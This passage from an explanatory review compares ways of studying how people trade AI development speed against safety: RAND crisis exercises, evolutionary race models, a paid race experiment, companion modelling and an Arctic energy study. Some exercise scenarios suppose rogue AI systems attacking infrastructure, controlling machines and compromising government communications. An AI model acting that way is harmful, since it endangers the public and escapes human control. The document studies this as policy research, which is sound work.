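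Most of the relevant recommendations would make this choice less painful. They include tracking job losses as they happen, authorising emergency spending in advance, and testing shorter working weeks and a universal basic income. If these measures worked, a country could adopt AI faster with less disruption. The recommendations leave open how much speed to give up if the measures fail.

The choice between speed and safety is clearer in the Two Moonshots scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario after six runs. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

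Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to obstruct China's progress or accelerate America's. Those who stressed safety would consider giving up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. Opinions also depended on how much time players thought they had and on whether they expected whoever reached AGI first to gain an advantage. Players who expected such an advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

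Predd and colleagues report only that players differed in what they emphasised. As with the patient player and the sceptic, this difference could reflect their estimates of the risk as well as their values, so it doesn't show that some players cared about the long term and others didn't.

In the other scenarios, slowing down was less clearly the cautious choice. In every run of Robot Insurgency, at least some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises, with 119 participants in total, about a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Even then, the tension between security and scientific and commercial progress helped shape the participants' recommendations.

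RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila ran exercises on a different downside of caution with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals were using an AI model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that others could run themselves, so restricting FlowGPT would achieve much less.

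### What ends up in the notes

These exercises are a good way to find out what officials don't know. In Robot Insurgency, players in every run wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might control. They then realised that they didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether the government had a way to turn them off, or how much damage a shutdown would do to the economy. They would also need help from the manufacturers, some of them abroad. A survey respondent could tick "shut down the affected systems" without considering any of these problems.

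It also brings out useful details that only one group thinks of. In one run, players pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications networks they were relying on to coordinate everyone else.

A researcher measuring preferences, though, would need to know who wanted what, and how strongly. Smith and colleagues sometimes say whether a subject came up in one, two or all of the runs, but they give no counts of individual choices. In two runs, for example, players disagreed about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared it would wreck equipment the country needed. Smith and colleagues report that the players reached no consensus, but not how many took each side. RAND's summaries of its other reports contain no individual votes either.

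Players discuss the courses of action that RAND supplies, combine them and suggest others. None of these options comes with both a stated delay and a stated reduction in risk, so researchers can't use the discussion to estimate how much delay players would accept for a given reduction in risk, as they could with a choice experiment.

Players also have no budget. In Robot Insurgency they asked for, among other things, secure communications, weapons against rogue AI, a private channel to Beijing, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. They didn't have to give up one of these to get another, so the list doesn't show which mattered most to them.

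The analysis probably makes the lists longer. Notetakers look for capabilities and playbooks that the conversation implies as well as those that players name, so the notes would tend to contain little from a player who thought existing powers were adequate. Analysts then judge which issues were decisive. For the 26 games about economic and societal impacts, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes and then had the results reviewed for accuracy. This seems a sensible way to find themes in many notes, but it could easily lose players' minority opinions.

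Some of this would be easy to fix. Before the discussion, each player could vote privately on the same few options, each listed with its length of delay and its risk, then vote again at the end. The first vote would record individual choices before the most senior person in the room had spoken, and comparing it with the second would show what the discussion had changed. One such vote in each of the ten Viral Uplift exercises would have given RAND 119 answers, enough to tell roughly what those invited experts wanted, though not what the public wants.

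The existing notes are more useful as a source of ideas to combine with other evidence, a use that doesn't depend on how many players supported each proposal. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) drew on five exercises, interviews and a literature review to work out what businesses and civil society could do about AI risk.

### Starting with a crisis

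RAND's exercises usually start after someone has already decided to deploy the AI. In Robot Insurgency, the vehicles and robots are already on the streets and people have died. The benefits of deploying them come up mainly as something a shutdown would interrupt. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if the prevention was disruptive.

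The story can also create urgency through a deadline. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of Cyber Surprise, in which a Chinese AI system is repairing the weaknesses that give American intelligence access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit the US and Taiwan, and the evidence suggests but doesn't prove that Beijing was involved. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared, and several spoke of "use it or lose it". Even a patient person has a reason to hurry in that situation, so the players' haste is weak evidence of how they would act without the deadline.

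Which responses seem urgent to players depends on the crisis. Two Moonshots opens with a Chinese bid for AGI, and players often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation. Robot Insurgency opens with an attack that turns out to be the work of AI, and every group looked for ways to turn machines off. The comparison is imperfect because the players and the questions differed, but someone who read only one of the two reports could get the wrong idea of how officials feel about the pace of AI.

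Decisions can be slow even in a crisis. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that players spent time debating whether the cyberattacks amounted to a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one.

RAND has a good reason to start this way, because if governments will make most of their AI policy in emergencies, planners need to know what officials would ask for in one. Delaying a release for a year of safety work is a different kind of decision, because a government or company has to make it before the harm occurs, when the benefits are easy to see and the danger is still a forecast. Backcasting returns players to that point, but they already know the disaster happened, which makes almost any precaution look worthwhile.

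Even so, looking back may help players see some drawbacks of precautions. When players in two Robot Insurgency runs considered building shutdown switches into products beforehand, they raised concerns about security and civil rights.

Researchers could measure the effect of the opening by randomly assigning groups different briefings before the same release decision: an ordinary product launch, an AI accident or a Chinese breakthrough. If the groups chose very different delays, at least part of the apparent preference would come from the briefing. Two-hour sessions are short enough to make this test practical. The further runs that Smith and colleagues propose would change the tools and plans available to the players but still begin with the attack.

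## The AI race as a formal game, in computer models and with paid players

Unlike players in role-play games and crisis exercises, players in a formal race game all choose between the same two moves, safe or unsafe development, and a formula sets the payoff for each combination of moves. Researchers first ran these games with simulated developers, and since 2024 they have also paid people to play them.

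Only the experiment with paid players records what people choose. The simulations show what follows from assumptions about payoffs and imitation, many of which the experiment reused.

### A race between simulated developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race between two developers with six ingredients:

- *W* is the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish.
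- *B* is the prize for finishing first. Developers who finish together share it.
- *s* is the speed of an unsafe developer. A safe developer has a speed of 1, so an unsafe one finishes in *W* ÷ *s* rounds.
- *c* is the cost of safety work, which a safe developer pays every round.
- *b* is the income from products along the way, which the two developers split in proportion to their speed.
- *pᵣ* is the probability that a developer who always skips safety suffers a disaster and loses everything. Skipping it half the time halves the probability.

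They also include inspections, which may catch an unsafe developer in any round and cost it that round's income.

Each developer follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means it starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

The simulated population has 100 developers, and each earns an average payoff from racing against the others. A randomly chosen developer then compares its payoff with someone else's and may switch to that strategy. If the other developer earns *d* more per round, the probability of switching is

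1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β*d*)),

where β sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. With β at 0.1, the value behind the main results, a developer copies a strategy that earns 20 more with a probability of 88%, and one that earns 20 less with a probability of 12%. Very occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues then calculate how much of the time, in the long run, the population spends in each strategy.

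The simulated developers have no attitudes toward risk or the future. Unsafe development spreads when it has a higher payoff than safe development, and the modellers set those payoffs.

### When unsafe development takes over

Suppose the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. Han and colleagues use these values for a short race, in which the prize is so large that income and costs along the way hardly matter. If we ignore those, two safe developers finish together and get 5,000 each, or 50 per round. Two unsafe developers also get 5,000 each, but in about 67 rounds, so they earn 75 per round before allowing for disasters. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, or 150 per round before allowing for disasters, and the rival gets nothing.

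| Disaster probability | Each of two safe developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer with a safe rival | What spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | Safe |

At 60%, each developer would earn 50 per round if everyone were safe, but the population ends up unsafe and each earns 30. This happens because in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones average 25 per round and the unsafe ones 45, so safe developers switch to being unsafe much more often than the reverse.

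Two conditions separate the cases. All-safe development pays more than all-unsafe development when

*pᵣ* > 1 − 1/*s*,

and safe strategies are the ones more likely to take over when

*pᵣ* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which adds up to three half-prizes. A safe developer wins one half-prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. At a speed of 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone.

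Retaliation doesn't help in a short race, because a conditionally safe developer falls behind in the first round, before it can copy its rival. More competitors make the problem worse, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. With five teams instead of two, the dilemma zone runs from 33% to 94%.

### Why a safety rule can reduce welfare

Outside the dilemma zone, developers already settle on the strategy that earns them the most. At a disaster probability of 90%, a rule requiring safety would change nothing because they already choose safety. At 20%, it would cut each developer's earnings from 60 to 50 per round. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should find out which zone a race is in before they intervene.

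In this argument, though, "welfare" means only the developers' average payoff. It excludes users and the public, who might benefit from getting AI sooner or be harmed by a disaster.

The lower threshold also implies a rate at which speed trades off against risk. At a speed of 1.5, finishing a third sooner is worth a one-in-three chance of losing everything. This rate follows from the decision to count payoffs per round, not from people's observed choices. Counting per round makes finishing in two-thirds of the time as good as winning a prize 50% larger.

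Counting outsiders could change the advice a lot. Suppose every disaster also caused the public a loss ten times the developer's. All-safe development would then be better above a disaster probability of about 3%, instead of 33%, and a rule that looked harmful at 20% would be well justified. Benefits to the public from earlier AI would raise the threshold again. Han and colleagues try a version in which a disaster also harms the rival developer, and in a short race neither threshold changes. But that is because a safe developer who has lost the race has very little left to lose, which isn't true of the public.

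In a very long race the prize is so distant that income along the way matters more, and the dilemma can reverse. With *b* at 4, *c* at 1 and no inspections, two safe developers earn 1 per round each and two unsafe ones earn 2 × (1 − *pᵣ*). Developers therefore earn more from unsafe development when *pᵣ* is below 50%, yet conditionally safe developers displace unsafe ones once *pᵣ* reaches 25%. Han and colleagues say regulators should encourage risk-taking in a case like this.

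That advice depends on a questionable detail of the payoffs. The model applies the disaster probability to developers who are always unsafe but not to conditionally safe developers, even though they skip safety in every round after the first when their rival is unsafe. If they faced the same risk, they would displace unsafe developers only when the disaster probability was above 50%, and there would be no reversed dilemma to correct. The gap does close in the version where a disaster hits both rivals.

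Later studies using this kind of model look for rules that work without exact knowledge of the risk. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares sanctions on all unsafe developers with sanctions only on those who had voluntarily promised to be safe. Both reduce unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Blanket sanctions also suppress it at low risk, where developers gain more from being unsafe. Promise-based sanctions avoid this, probably because developers won't promise safety when they all gain from skipping it. They would probably work badly if most of the harm fell on outsiders, because developers would then have little motive to promise safety.

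Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, vary who competes with whom. The results barely change when every developer has the same number of rivals, but unsafe development becomes much less common when a few developers have very many rivals and most have few. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could therefore influence the whole field through a small number of firms. However, the simulated developers copy one another's safety practices in a way that real companies may not.

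### The same race with paid players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the developers. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main statistical analysis covers 338. The average age of those 338 was 28.5, and 44% were South African and 11% Polish.

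Each participant represented a company in a "technological race" against one other participant. The instructions don't mention AI. The rules were as follows:

- In each round both players choose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moves the player 1 step forward and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps.
- If both choose safe, each earns 1 unit that round. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If they choose differently, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.
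- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round it ends with a probability of 0.2, an uncertainty that works somewhat like a discount rate. The average length is nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly said ten.
- The player who has moved furthest wins 100 units. If the players tie, each gets 50.
- A winner, or each player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe.

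The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players could see both sides' progress, earnings and accumulated risk throughout. They received a fixed £2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus whatever they earned in the game. The prize was worth another £2.

A player who loses the race keeps the earnings from each round and can't suffer a setback, however often they chose unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who had language models play the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, also note this asymmetry. It matters a good deal for interpreting the human results.

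### A nine-round example

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and each player makes the same choice every time. If both play safe, each earns 9 units from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize, for a total of 59. An unsafe player with a safe rival earns 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 if there is no setback. With a maximum risk of 60%, this player has a 40% chance of keeping that total, so the expected payoff is 48.6. If both play unsafe, each earns 9 × 2 + 50 = 68 before accounting for the risk.

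| Player | Rival | Expected units at 10% risk | At 60% risk | At 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

At 10% risk, unsafe play earns more whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. At 60% and 90%, the best choice is to match the rival. Safe play earns 59 against a safe rival, which is more than unsafe play earns. Against an unsafe rival, safe play earns 5.4 at both risk levels, while unsafe play earns 27.2 at 60% and 6.8 at 90%.

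Unsafe play may therefore come from distrust of the rival, as with the racer in the release decision. At 60% risk, safe play is the better bet only if the player thinks there is at least a 68% chance that the rival will play safe. At 90% risk, a 3% chance is enough.

Players can change their choice from round to round. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can choose unsafe just once, finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. In a nine-round race, this plan has an expected payoff of 109.2, 103.0 or 99.4 at the three risk levels, far above the 59 from playing safe throughout. Universal safety is therefore unstable in this game, even when the maximum risk is 90%, unless players expect their rivals to retaliate.

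The opposite strategy works against an unsafe rival. A player can choose safe in the first round and unsafe in the other eight, finish half a step behind, and keep 16.6 units with no risk of a setback. At 90% risk, this beats the 6.8 units from matching the rival throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han note that deliberately staying behind can be safer than winning. A player who chooses unsafe in eight of the nine rounds could therefore be as cautious as the game allows.

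### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, to show that they hadn't chosen them to fit the results. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose unsafe. To measure that attitude, they had participants choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70.

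The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 55.8% of the time at 60% risk and 56.4% of the time at 90%. The gambles they chose did not predict their choices in the race.

With 105 people in one group and 136 in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the risk levels. The result is still surprising, because the confidence needed to justify safe play falls from 68% to 3% between them. Few participants may have worked out what the different plans would pay. Those at 90% risk may have realised that they could play unsafe and lose on purpose, or both risk levels may have seemed high. The choices alone don't show which of these explanations is right.

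Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after behaviour in the first two groups differed from their model's predictions. Participants in the 10% group chose the unsafe option 64.0% of the time. In a simple comparison, they chose it significantly more often than either of the other groups, but the difference is no longer significant when the analysis includes age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. One chart caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference.

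The groups also took part on different dates, and South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. Nationality didn't significantly predict unsafe choices, so that difference may not matter much, but random assignment during the same weeks would have settled the question.

### What the exploratory analysis found

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices participants made from the second round onwards, and reported three.

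Participants were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one of the simpler analyses, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

This is the best supported of the three patterns, but its size is uncertain. Some pairs played unsafe more than others throughout, and in such a pair almost any unsafe choice will follow an unsafe move by the rival, whether or not the players are reacting to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis allows for these differences between pairs. For a player who has just chosen safe in a level race, it estimates that an unsafe move by the rival multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, compared with 1.9 in the equivalent main analysis. The estimate narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The true influence could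 be larger if some pairs became unsafe because the players reacted to each other early on.

The evidence for an effect of race position, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. Race position is significant in only one of the four main analyses that include it, and only barely (*p* = 0.048). In that analysis, players who were further behind chose unsafe more often when both players had just chosen safe. The estimate was slightly in the opposite direction when the player had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival. In the two simpler analyses, players who were ahead chose unsafe a little more often, but the difference was not significant.

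Even if the pattern is real, it has two possible explanations. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that people who fall behind take risks to catch up. But people who have given up on winning also have a reason to choose the unsafe option. It earns them 1.4 units more per round at no risk, because losers can't suffer a setback. Applying the setback to losers as well would show which explanation is right.

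Third, participants whose first choice was unsafe had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing unsafe later. This pattern was significant in the simplest analysis that included it and only marginal in the others.

Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of the three patterns shows cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players did before it. They also built a new evolutionary model with four strategies, adding one that starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies players copy, unsafe play almost disappears from the model at 90% risk, whereas the participants chose it more than half the time. To fit the data, the researchers had to make payoffs 200 times less influential and increase random switching between strategies. A population that switches largely at random will have a middling rate of unsafe play under many different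 theories, so the fit is only weak evidence for theirs.

### A private risk and no early benefit

The experiment is good evidence that people will often choose the riskier option in a competition for real money, even when winning that way could cost them all their earnings. It doesn't show how people weigh AI's early benefits against harm to the public or to later generations.

The setback takes money only from the player who caused it, and within minutes, so a participant who cares about people born in 2100 cannot act on that concern in the game. Someone who plays safe at 90% risk may simply want to keep their bonus.

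The experiment also leaves out the early benefit. In the 2019 model, unsafe developers finish sooner. In the experiment, a random draw ends the race regardless of what the players choose, so an extra half-step helps a player only by putting them ahead. Unsafe development therefore saves no rounds, and calculating a trade-off rate would require a difference in rounds.

The experiment also didn't include a version without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk but kept the competition constant. They can therefore describe how people behave in a race, but not how much of the unsafe behaviour the race caused.

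Fairly small changes would bring the game closer to the question. A setback could reduce a donation to charity or the pay of the following month's participants. Unsafe choices could end the race earlier and start a stream of payments to outsiders. Some participants could develop alone. Before each choice, participants could also state how likely they think their rival is to play safe, which would separate those who distrust the rival from those who don't mind the risk. The original experiment asked participants what they had expected from their rival, but only in an open question at the end, when they already knew what the rival had done. Fernández Domingos and Han don't report the answers and plan to leave them out of the public data.

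### Related experiments

A second paid experiment on AI development races is hard to find, although one may well exist. The most similar experiments test parts of the situation. Economists have run many tournament experiments, and Fernández Domingos and Han summarise them as showing that people often take greater risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. A patent-race experiment that Daniel Zizzo published in 2002 had repeated rounds and uncertain progress. But these studies rarely combine a risky choice that speeds up progress with a danger that builds up as players keep choosing it.

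In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) study the fear of falling behind among people who use AI. Their experiments measured parents' demand for unrestricted AI tools for teenagers' education, with real incentives attached to the answers. This choice is closer to everyday life than a race between imaginary companies, and parents have to think about someone else's future. But they are deciding whether to adopt a product that already exists, and declining it doesn't make it any safer.

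*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an informal test with 42 volunteers from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk. The volunteers estimated the probability of four kinds of cooperation between the US and China, about half of them after responding to a crisis as the American president. Such estimates could help researchers interpret moves in a race game, but they show what people believe about governments, not how they would choose between speed and safety.

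### When the harm falls on everyone

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons and argues that many of the most severe risks from advanced AI may fall first and most directly on its developers and immediate users. If so, the private setback in the experiment is partly realistic, though a developer's own losses could still be a tiny part of the total.

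*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and a catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one caused it. When the same resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if someone reaches AGI. Beyond a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off.

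An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm would lose 20 in a catastrophe and gain 1 from winning the prize. If the other firms race without it, the risk of catastrophe is 20%, so it expects to lose 4. If it joins, it has an even chance of winning the prize, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the risk rises to 22% and the expected loss from catastrophe to 4.4. Joining therefore leaves it with −3.9, slightly better than the −4 from staying out. The firm would prefer that nobody raced, but it joins because staying out would only lower the risk from 22% to 20%.

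In the private-risk game, by contrast, a player who fears the setback can avoid it completely by playing safe. Choices in that game are therefore weak evidence of how the same person would behave when playing safe protects them only if others do it too. An experimenter could test that behavior directly by having one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings.

The shared danger also gives rivals a reason to match each other's restraint. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, the model implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. This prediction assumes that firms calculate correctly. Participants in the 2026 experiment did tend to answer safe moves with safe moves, which is mildly encouraging, but they could not make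 binding promises.

Other recent work includes users in the race. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), simulated users decide when to adopt an AI system and how often to check its output, while developers decide whether to pay for safety. Regulators shape the conditions but don't adapt their behaviour. Users who check often can punish an unsafe developer by leaving, but users who have learned to trust the developer may stop checking. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* lists as an open question when users' trust would slow a risky race and when it would speed one up. The answer depends partly on how much risk real users would accept for earlier access, which modellers would have to ask them.

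## Building agent-based models together with stakeholders

Modellers who want to know how much risk users would accept can ask those users to help build the model. Researchers decided how the simulated developers behave in the race models, but in companion modelling the people being modelled supply the rules, act them out in a role-play game and correct the computer version.

Researchers linked to CIRAD, a French centre for agricultural research, developed companion modelling in the 1990s to help people manage shared land, water and forests. *Our Companion Modelling Approach* (Barreteau, 2003), a charter signed by twelve researchers, gives the method two aims, to understand complex systems and to support collective decisions. The signatories wanted to improve how people decide, with everyone's views in the open, but did not claim to find the best decision. They also did not aim to measure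 what each participant would give up.

### Three days in Senegal

*Multi-agent systems and role games* (Bousquet, Barreteau and colleagues, 2002) describes six early projects. One of them, SelfCormas, began in 1998 in northern Senegal, where crop farmers and herders had to share land and water. The rural council at Ross-Bethio organised three workshops for about 25 people each. Two of the workshops were in Wolof, with villagers who could not read.

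1. On the first day, participants listed what each kind of land user needs, such as good soil or a short walk to water, and agreed on the list. They also corrected maps based on those needs.
2. On the second day, they played. Each round stood for a month, and players moved paper notes around the map to show where they would farm or graze. They then discussed the conflicts and shortages that had come up and chose futures to test, such as population growth or new canals.
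3. Before the third day, the modellers programmed the game as an agent-based model. The computer first replayed the previous day's game, so that players could recognise their own moves. Everyone then watched the chosen futures unfold, argued about them and suggested others.

The main reason to use a computer is speed. Playing a game takes so long that a group can try only a few approaches, but the computerised version is much quicker (Badham, 2019).

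Participants in one workshop debated setting aside rangeland, which had been a taboo subject. In another area, participants agreed on new rules for access to water. Bousquet and colleagues think the participants trusted the simulations about as much as they should have, because they had made the simplifications themselves and knew the model couldn't predict the future.

### What each step adds to an interview

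The first day of the workshop showed what the herders wanted, as an interview could have, but also how their neighbours reacted. Participants had to approve one another's minimum requirements, which are useful to know because they mark the point where someone stops trading. A herder may accept a longer walk to pasture in return for fewer conflicts with the farmers, but he won't accept having no water.

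Playing a game shows what people do when their needs conflict. In the mountains of northern Vietnam, researchers found that villagers were sometimes reluctant to answer formal questions. The researchers had about ten players at a time manage imaginary households on a board of 1,600 wooden cubes, covering roughly six simulated years in a day. They set each household's size, rice fields and buffaloes but imposed no social rules, so players could elect a headman or create a common pasture if they felt the need. A player who proposes a common pasture reveals what he would give up if others did the same, which he may never have considered before buffaloes damaged rice fields in the game.

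In the Vietnamese project, researchers still interviewed players individually over the next three days, asking about their moves and comparing those moves with what the players did at home. In a French game about grazing and forest fires, players gave their reasons during play. The designers first asked them to justify every action in writing, but this made them less spontaneous. The designers then had people play in pairs and explain their choices to each other while an observer listened. These explanations could help a researcher distinguish a player who doesn't mind the fire risk from one who thinks the risk is small.

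When stakeholders correct the computer model, they reveal preferences that the game never tested. For example, if the simulated herders always go to the nearest grass, a real herder might object that he would walk further to avoid a quarrel with his cousin. The modeller can then add that preference to the rules.

Participants can then compare policies on the computer and see consequences that would take too long to appear in a game. For example, researchers in Madagascar used a model to simulate the effects over decades of contracts for managing plant resources. If participants change their minds after seeing the results, they may have made their first choice because they were mistaken about what the policy would do.

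All this works only if players pursue their own aims. In an earlier Senegalese game, about irrigation, each player drew random cards that set a social status, a goal for the plot and a rule for repaying loans. As in the AI role-plays, following an assigned role doesn't show the player's own preferences. But players could change some cards between seasons, and those changes are better evidence of what they prefer. Daré and Barreteau (2003), in *A role-playing game in irrigated system negotiation*, found that players' real social background also interfered with their roles. That is useful for studying the village, but it means each choice reflects both the assigned role and the player.

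Designers differ on whether stakeholders should play their own roles. In a game about pine trees spreading over pasture in southern France, only local managers could take part, and each played their own role. The land-use game in i2Insights' *Agent-based modelling for knowledge synthesis and decision support* did not let players take the role of their real occupation. Swapping roles is a good way to teach farmers about the difficulties herders face.

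People may bluff or otherwise act strategically even when they play themselves. To prevent this, Barreteau, Bousquet and Attonaty (2001), in *Role-playing games for opening the black box of multi-agent systems*, suggest using neutral players while the stakeholders watch. This protects the test of the model but removes the people whose choices a preference study needs. Barreteau and colleagues also warn against mixing superiors and subordinates in one game.

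### When one stakeholder has several jobs

Most companion models are built for one place. In *A Role-Based Multi-Agent Model for Climate Adaptation Deliberation Across Living Labs*, Gürcan, Herbert and colleagues (2026) propose one that towns and regions could share. The project's living labs are settings where local people examine proposals for adapting to climate change. The decision steps are the same in every lab, but each lab supplies its own stakeholders, criteria, communication links and measures of urgency.

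Modellers can take these inputs from workshops, interviews and documents. Participants also compare criteria two at a time, which shows roughly how much weight they give each one. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) suggest using language models to turn people's descriptions of a problem into a first draft of such a model.

Each stakeholder, usually a group or an organisation, becomes one simulated agent with one or more of four roles. Expert evaluators score the proposal, disseminators pass scores on, positioning agents form a view for or against, and decision-makers settle the outcome. A city department might assess whether a flood barrier is feasible, inform residents about it and help decide whether to build it. Splitting the department into three agents would be misleading, since it does all three jobs.

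The simulation has four phases:

1. It loads the stakeholders, their roles, the criteria and the links between them.
2. Expert scores travel along those links. Where experts disagree, the model combines their scores, giving more weight to those with greater legitimacy.
3. Each positioning agent works out how satisfied it is, using its own weights and whatever scores have reached it. It then adjusts its position in response to its contacts, over one or more rounds.
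4. The decision-makers combine official expert advice with the positions they observe, which gives a utility (a score for how attractive an option is) for accepting, rejecting or revising the proposal.

Gürcan and colleagues describe the calculation only in words, but a simplified example shows what can happen in the third phase. Suppose a residents' group gives flood protection a weight of 0.6 and cost a weight of 0.4, and supports any proposal whose weighted average score is at least 0.5. Experts score a barrier at 0.8 for protection and 0.3 for cost. If the group receives both scores, the average is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, and it supports the barrier. If it receives only the cost score, the average is 0.3 and it opposes the barrier, even though it cares about flooding just as much.

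Urgency and public visibility affect how much stakeholders engage and how many rounds of influence take place, but they aren't part of this average. Unlike a show of hands at a public meeting, the model records each step, so a researcher could see whether a group opposed a proposal because of its own priorities, missing information or pressure from others.

This is still a design, and Gürcan and colleagues have yet to check the roles and settings with participants or compare the simulated decisions with real ones. Treating each group as a single agent also hides disagreement within it, which would matter a great deal for a group such as "citizens".

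### Fifteen per cent or ninety-one

An experiment in the Arctic shows that people's answers can depend heavily on how they give them. Longyearbyen, a small town on Svalbard about 950 km from mainland Norway, has to run its own energy system. It has closed its coal plant and now relies on diesel. In March 2024, Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues invited 126 residents, about 5% of the population, to design a replacement energy system on a screen in public places (*Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*, 2025).

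The software is an optimisation model with no simulated people. Participants used five sliders to set investment in wind, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The researchers had calculated 56,050 workable systems beforehand, so the screen could rule out designs that would leave the town short of energy. It also showed how each change affected seven measures, including total cost, emissions and vulnerability to disruption. Designs could cost up to 125% more than the cheapest workable system.

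After submitting a design, participants answered a question about how much extra cost they would accept to get more of what they wanted.

| Extra cost above the cheapest system | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| What participants said they would accept | 15% | 26% |
| What their own designs cost | 91% | 81% |

Nobody had to pay for a design, so both figures are stated preferences that people gave in different ways, although Vågerö and colleagues call the designs revealed preferences.

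Vågerö and colleagues offer several explanations. The screen showed cost as a percentage for the whole town, which is harder to relate to than a household bill. The Norwegian government subsidises Longyearbyen heavily, so some residents may have expected someone else to pay. Everyone started from the same arbitrary design, which may have drawn their answers towards it. Most sessions lasted only 5 to 20 minutes. As far as the researchers know, nobody read the information sheet, although people asked questions.

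The subsidy can explain the gap only if people thought about their own money when they answered the question and about the government's money when they moved the sliders. That is quite possible, because a question about what you would accept sounds more personal.

The range of the sliders probably matters too. Suppose extra cost rises in proportion to a design's distance from the cheapest one. With five sliders, the share of available designs that cost at most *x*% extra is (*x* ÷ 125)⁵. Only about one design in 40,000 would cost 15% extra or less, and half would cost at least 109% extra. Real costs won't follow this formula exactly, but someone who moved the sliders without watching the total would probably choose an expensive design. If extra cost had been capped at 50%, the median design couldn't have cost 91% extra.

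However, participants who said they had prioritised a measure did better on it, on average, than those who hadn't. This was true of every measure except the price of heat. Participants seem to have understood what the sliders did, but perhaps not how quickly the improvements added up.

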